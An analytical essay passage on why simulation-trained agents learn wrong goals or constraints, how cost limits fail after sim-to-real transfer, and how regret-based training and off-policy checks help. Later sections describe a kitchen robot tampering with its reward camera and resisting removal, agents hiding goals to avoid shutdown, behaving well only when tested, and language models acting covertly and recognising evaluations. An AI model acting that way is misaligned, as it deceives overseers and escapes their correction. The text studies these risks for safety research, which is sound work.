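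An agent's own success can also change its conditions. In one of Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and a shield destroys the first monster that hits it. An agent trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed them all, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, at the expense of apples. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this.

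In a second gridworld, the agent never stopped learning and the world never reset. It earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became good at chopping, it cleared nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop less. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth to zero, the trees died out for good. The continually adapting agent that Silver and Sutton want would often face this problem, because every new skill changes which behaviour is sustainable.

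These experiments show that a correct reward doesn't guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal, but they give little evidence of how often agents learn the wrong one. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they built many of their examples to fail. Langosco and colleagues, however, think the preconditions are common. The training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some simpler goal must usually coincide with the intended one. A general agent's training would almost certainly meet both conditions.

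### Learning the wrong constraint

The same thing can happen with a cost function, even a correct one. Suppose the simulator assigns a cost of 50 when the kitchen robot hits the toddler, and the limit on average cost is 25. Simulated toddlers are nearly always on their feet, so the robot learns to avoid small objects only when they move. A toddler lies asleep on the floor in one simulated evening out of 200, and the robot hits the child each time. This adds only 0.25 to the average cost, so it has little effect on the Lagrangian penalty. The robot would be dangerous in a home where the toddler naps on the kitchen rug every day.

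Sending the robot a cost signal during use wouldn't necessarily correct this. The agent with the coloured spheres also received evidence that it was doing badly but had not learned to act on it. SCARED trains agents to respond to costs as they occur, but this response is also learned and may fail in conditions unlike those of training.

Greater capability can make the problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a learned model of the world and a learned model of the reward. If the reward model is systematically biased, a better world model makes the agent better at planning towards the wrong goal. Leike and colleagues' point that agents have an incentive to become more robust therefore applies to skills, but agents have no such incentive to correct a goal that worked well throughout training.

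### How much variety helps

The obvious remedy is to vary the simulator so that pursuing the wrong goal is no longer rewarded. Surprisingly little variety is often enough. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels. Shah and colleagues' agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins in the rightmost fifth. But the amount of variety needed depends on the task. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, they had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on its location.

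In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three kinds of maze and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and a simpler one required different behaviour. With domain randomization, the standard method of drawing training levels at random, agents in two kinds of maze learned the wrong goal unless this share was at least about 10 per cent. In the third kind, 1 per cent was enough for agents to learn the intended goal.

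If total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and the intended goal and a wrong goal call for different behaviour in only one level in a hundred, an agent that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 reward per level on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average score can therefore produce an agent with either goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to choose the levels by regret, the amount by which a policy $\pi$ falls short of the best policy for level $\theta$:

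$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V$ is the expected reward. A second program looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is out of its usual place, so such levels become common in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward on any mixture of levels. In the corner maze, every version of this method worked when 1 per cent of the original levels separated the two goals.

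The strongest version handled even the rarest such levels, but it needed a program to calculate the best possible score for each one. In the maze with keys and chests, one version that estimated this score from experience did worse than domain randomization. All versions also needed a source of levels that separated the goals, and a correct reward in those levels.

Using an agent to design training levels that expose another agent's weaknesses should work better as agents improve, since a more capable designer will find weaknesses more easily. It suits a simulation-trained agent because engineers can generate huge numbers of new levels. But the designer can only vary what the simulator contains. CoinRun's training levels varied in almost everything except the position of the coin, which was always at the end, and agents learned to head for the end of the level instead of the coin. Shah and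 colleagues note that any training has many such fixed features and that it is difficult to anticipate which will matter. More levels don't always make an agent safer, either. In SafeLife, agents trained with AUP tended to cause more side effects as the number of training levels rose.

### Cost limits after transfer

A policy can also learn the right constraint and still exceed its limit if real floors are more slippery than simulated ones. Domain randomization usually limits the *average* safety cost over many simulators. Suppose a policy incurs a safety cost of 5 per evening in nine tenths of the simulated kitchens and 150 in the rest. The average is 19.5, which is below a limit of 25, but in a real kitchen of the second type the policy would incur 150 every evening.

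As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, found that domain randomization often breaks cost limits in practice. They also derived a bound on how far the real cost can exceed the simulated one:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[C_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[D].$$

$D$ is the distance between the simulator's predicted next state and the real one, and $L$ measures how sharply future cost changes with the state. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $L=1$, an average error of 0.1 per step could raise the cost by as much as 9.9, because each error can affect everything that follows.

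Nobody can measure $D$ without real data, so SPiDR uses disagreement among differently configured simulators as a substitute. During training, it adds to the cost wherever their predictions diverge, which keeps the agent away from situations the simulators can't predict reliably. As and colleagues tested policies trained this way on two real robotic platforms, where they met their cost limits without any real-world practice and outperformed the alternatives. This is encouraging because most constrained RL results come from simulators alone. But if every simulator omits the toddler, their predictions won't diverge over it, and SPiDR will add no cost for that danger. Cao and Bansal's car had the same problem on its slippery patch.

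Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, instead check each new policy against real data before anyone uses it. Their method, Dejavu, requires a safe policy $\pi$ that is already at work. It records what happens under that policy and estimates what would have happened under the new policy $\tilde\pi$, by weighting the cost at each step $t$ by

$$\rho_{0:t}=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)} .$$

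If the new policy is twice as likely to pass close to the toddler as the old one, costs that follow such a pass count double. Dejavu calculates an upper bound on the new policy's expected cost and approves the policy only if that bound is below the limit.

Repeated tests would eventually let an unsafe policy through by chance, so Dejavu divides a fixed probability of error among all future tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets half of it, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and the total never exceeds the fixed probability, however many tests follow. A bad simulator can increase the amount of real data needed, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee. Tangri and Calliess report that experiments on three benchmarks with deliberately inaccurate simulators support the theory.

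Dejavu is much better suited to routine updates than to a new kind of agent. It can't assess an action that the old policy never takes. Moderate differences between the policies also compound over time. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of ten successive actions, an episode containing those actions gets a weight of 1,024, and a few such episodes dominate the estimate. The unforeseen strategies that investors hope for are therefore the hardest to approve. The guarantee also covers only the average cost and assumes that the environment's rules stay the same.

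### Intervening in the reward

So far the wrong goals have been things like corners and keys. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently capable planner would also consider the reward signal itself as a possible goal.

Suppose a camera counts the plates in the cupboard and software turns the count into the kitchen robot's reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the robot has experienced: reward depends on the plates, or it depends on what the camera sees. The robot can find out by holding a photograph of a full cupboard in front of the lens. Say that its ordinary work earns 0.8 per evening. The photograph would earn 1 every evening if the second hypothesis is right, and otherwise costs the robot one evening's reward. If the robot gives the second hypothesis a probability of only 10 per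 cent and plans for $n$ evenings, the experiment is worthwhile when

$$0.1\,n+0.9\times0.8\,(n-1)>0.8\,n,$$

that is, when $n$ is more than 36. If the trick works, the robot has a reason to stop anyone from removing the photograph. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that it would then keep acquiring resources to make its reward more secure, which would bring a very capable agent into conflict with people.

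Rainbow and A2C learned a crude version of this trick when they stood under the bucket in the tomato gridworld. But they found the bucket by trial and error, whereas the argument is about an agent that works out such a trick in advance.

The argument assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as a person does, plans rationally when it is uncertain, and has no strong built-in preference for the intended hypothesis. It also assumes that testing the other hypothesis takes few resources, that some way of intervening exists, and that the agent can overcome people who try to stop it.

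The assumption about built-in preferences seems the most doubtful. The CoinRun agent learned to run right, a simpler goal than reaching the coin or maximizing its reward. This supports Turner's view that trained agents don't automatically pursue reward, but it doesn't show that they are safe, because the agent didn't pursue the designers' goal either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that tampering with reward can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization. On that view, the risk of tampering depends on how likely training is to produce this particular wrong goal, which nobody has measured for a capable planner.

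The way the agent receives its reward matters too. AdA, for example, has no access to the software that scores it. In a sealed simulator, no agent can put a photograph in front of the camera, so it never gets evidence against the second hypothesis. An agent that leaves the simulator and keeps learning from real sensors, as Silver and Sutton propose, can first try this when mistakes are no longer harmless. As a partial defence, Leike and colleagues describe letting the agent learn about the reward for a situation from other situations as well, so that it can detect a corrupted source. A short planning horizon, as in MONA, also removes the motive to tamper with the reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne discuss other designs to which their argument might not apply.

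### Tests that a capable agent can recognise

In *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues argue that testing a trained agent won't catch all these failures if the agent is sufficiently capable and plans over long periods. A test is dangerous if it gives such an agent a real opportunity to escape human control. If it doesn't, the agent may recognise this and behave well until a real opportunity comes. They conclude that governments shouldn't permit developers to build such agents.

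Shah and colleagues note that an agent hiding a different goal to avoid being shut down would behave in training exactly like one that does what its designers want, so their scores would be the same. This also weakens statistical evidence from simulated trials, because three million simulated evenings without a fire show that fires happen on fewer than one evening in a million only if the robot behaves the same way outside testing.

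In Leike and colleagues' absent supervisor gridworld, the agent loses 30 points for taking a forbidden shortcut, but only when the supervisor is present, which is in half of the episodes. If the agent couldn't tell whether the supervisor was present, it would lose an average of 15 points by taking the shortcut, more than it would gain by saving steps. Leike and colleagues therefore suggest random inspections. But an inspection deters an agent only if someone can still penalise it afterwards, so inspections wouldn't deter an action that puts the agent beyond human control.

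The *Science* argument is convincing for an agent that has a hidden goal, plans far ahead and can recognise a test, but it doesn't show that training will produce such an agent. Tests are still useful for catching ordinary failures, such as running past the coin, which an agent has no reason to hide. For deliberate deception, Shah and colleagues suggest looking for evidence inside the network, because a system that deceives people must somehow represent that they would object. They add that such a system might also learn to hide this evidence.

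### Test awareness in language models

The closest evidence on whether agents can recognise tests comes from language models. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were tests. Given one random transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

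In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found that recognising a test changes how models behave. They trained OpenAI models not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from users. Covert actions became much rarer, but references to being tested also became more common in the models' written reasoning. The researchers then altered this reasoning and found that the more it treated the situation as a test, the less often the models acted covertly. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

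Both results come from 2025 language models, and they transfer imperfectly to an agent trained in simulation. A language model's training text includes descriptions of AI safety tests, some much like the ones it faces. An agent trained only in XLand would have no concept of an evaluator and, at first, no evidence of anything outside its simulator. It also might not write out its reasoning in words, which would leave researchers without that source of evidence.

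But an agent can behave differently in a test without having the concept of one. Simulated light, friction and people all differ slightly from real ones, and a policy can respond to these differences as the gridworld agents responded to the supervisor's presence. Engineers could make the differences harder to detect by mixing recordings from real kitchens into the tests. This would be difficult in a test of whether the agent would seize control of something important, because the agent would have to be unable to tell the simulated opportunity from a real one.
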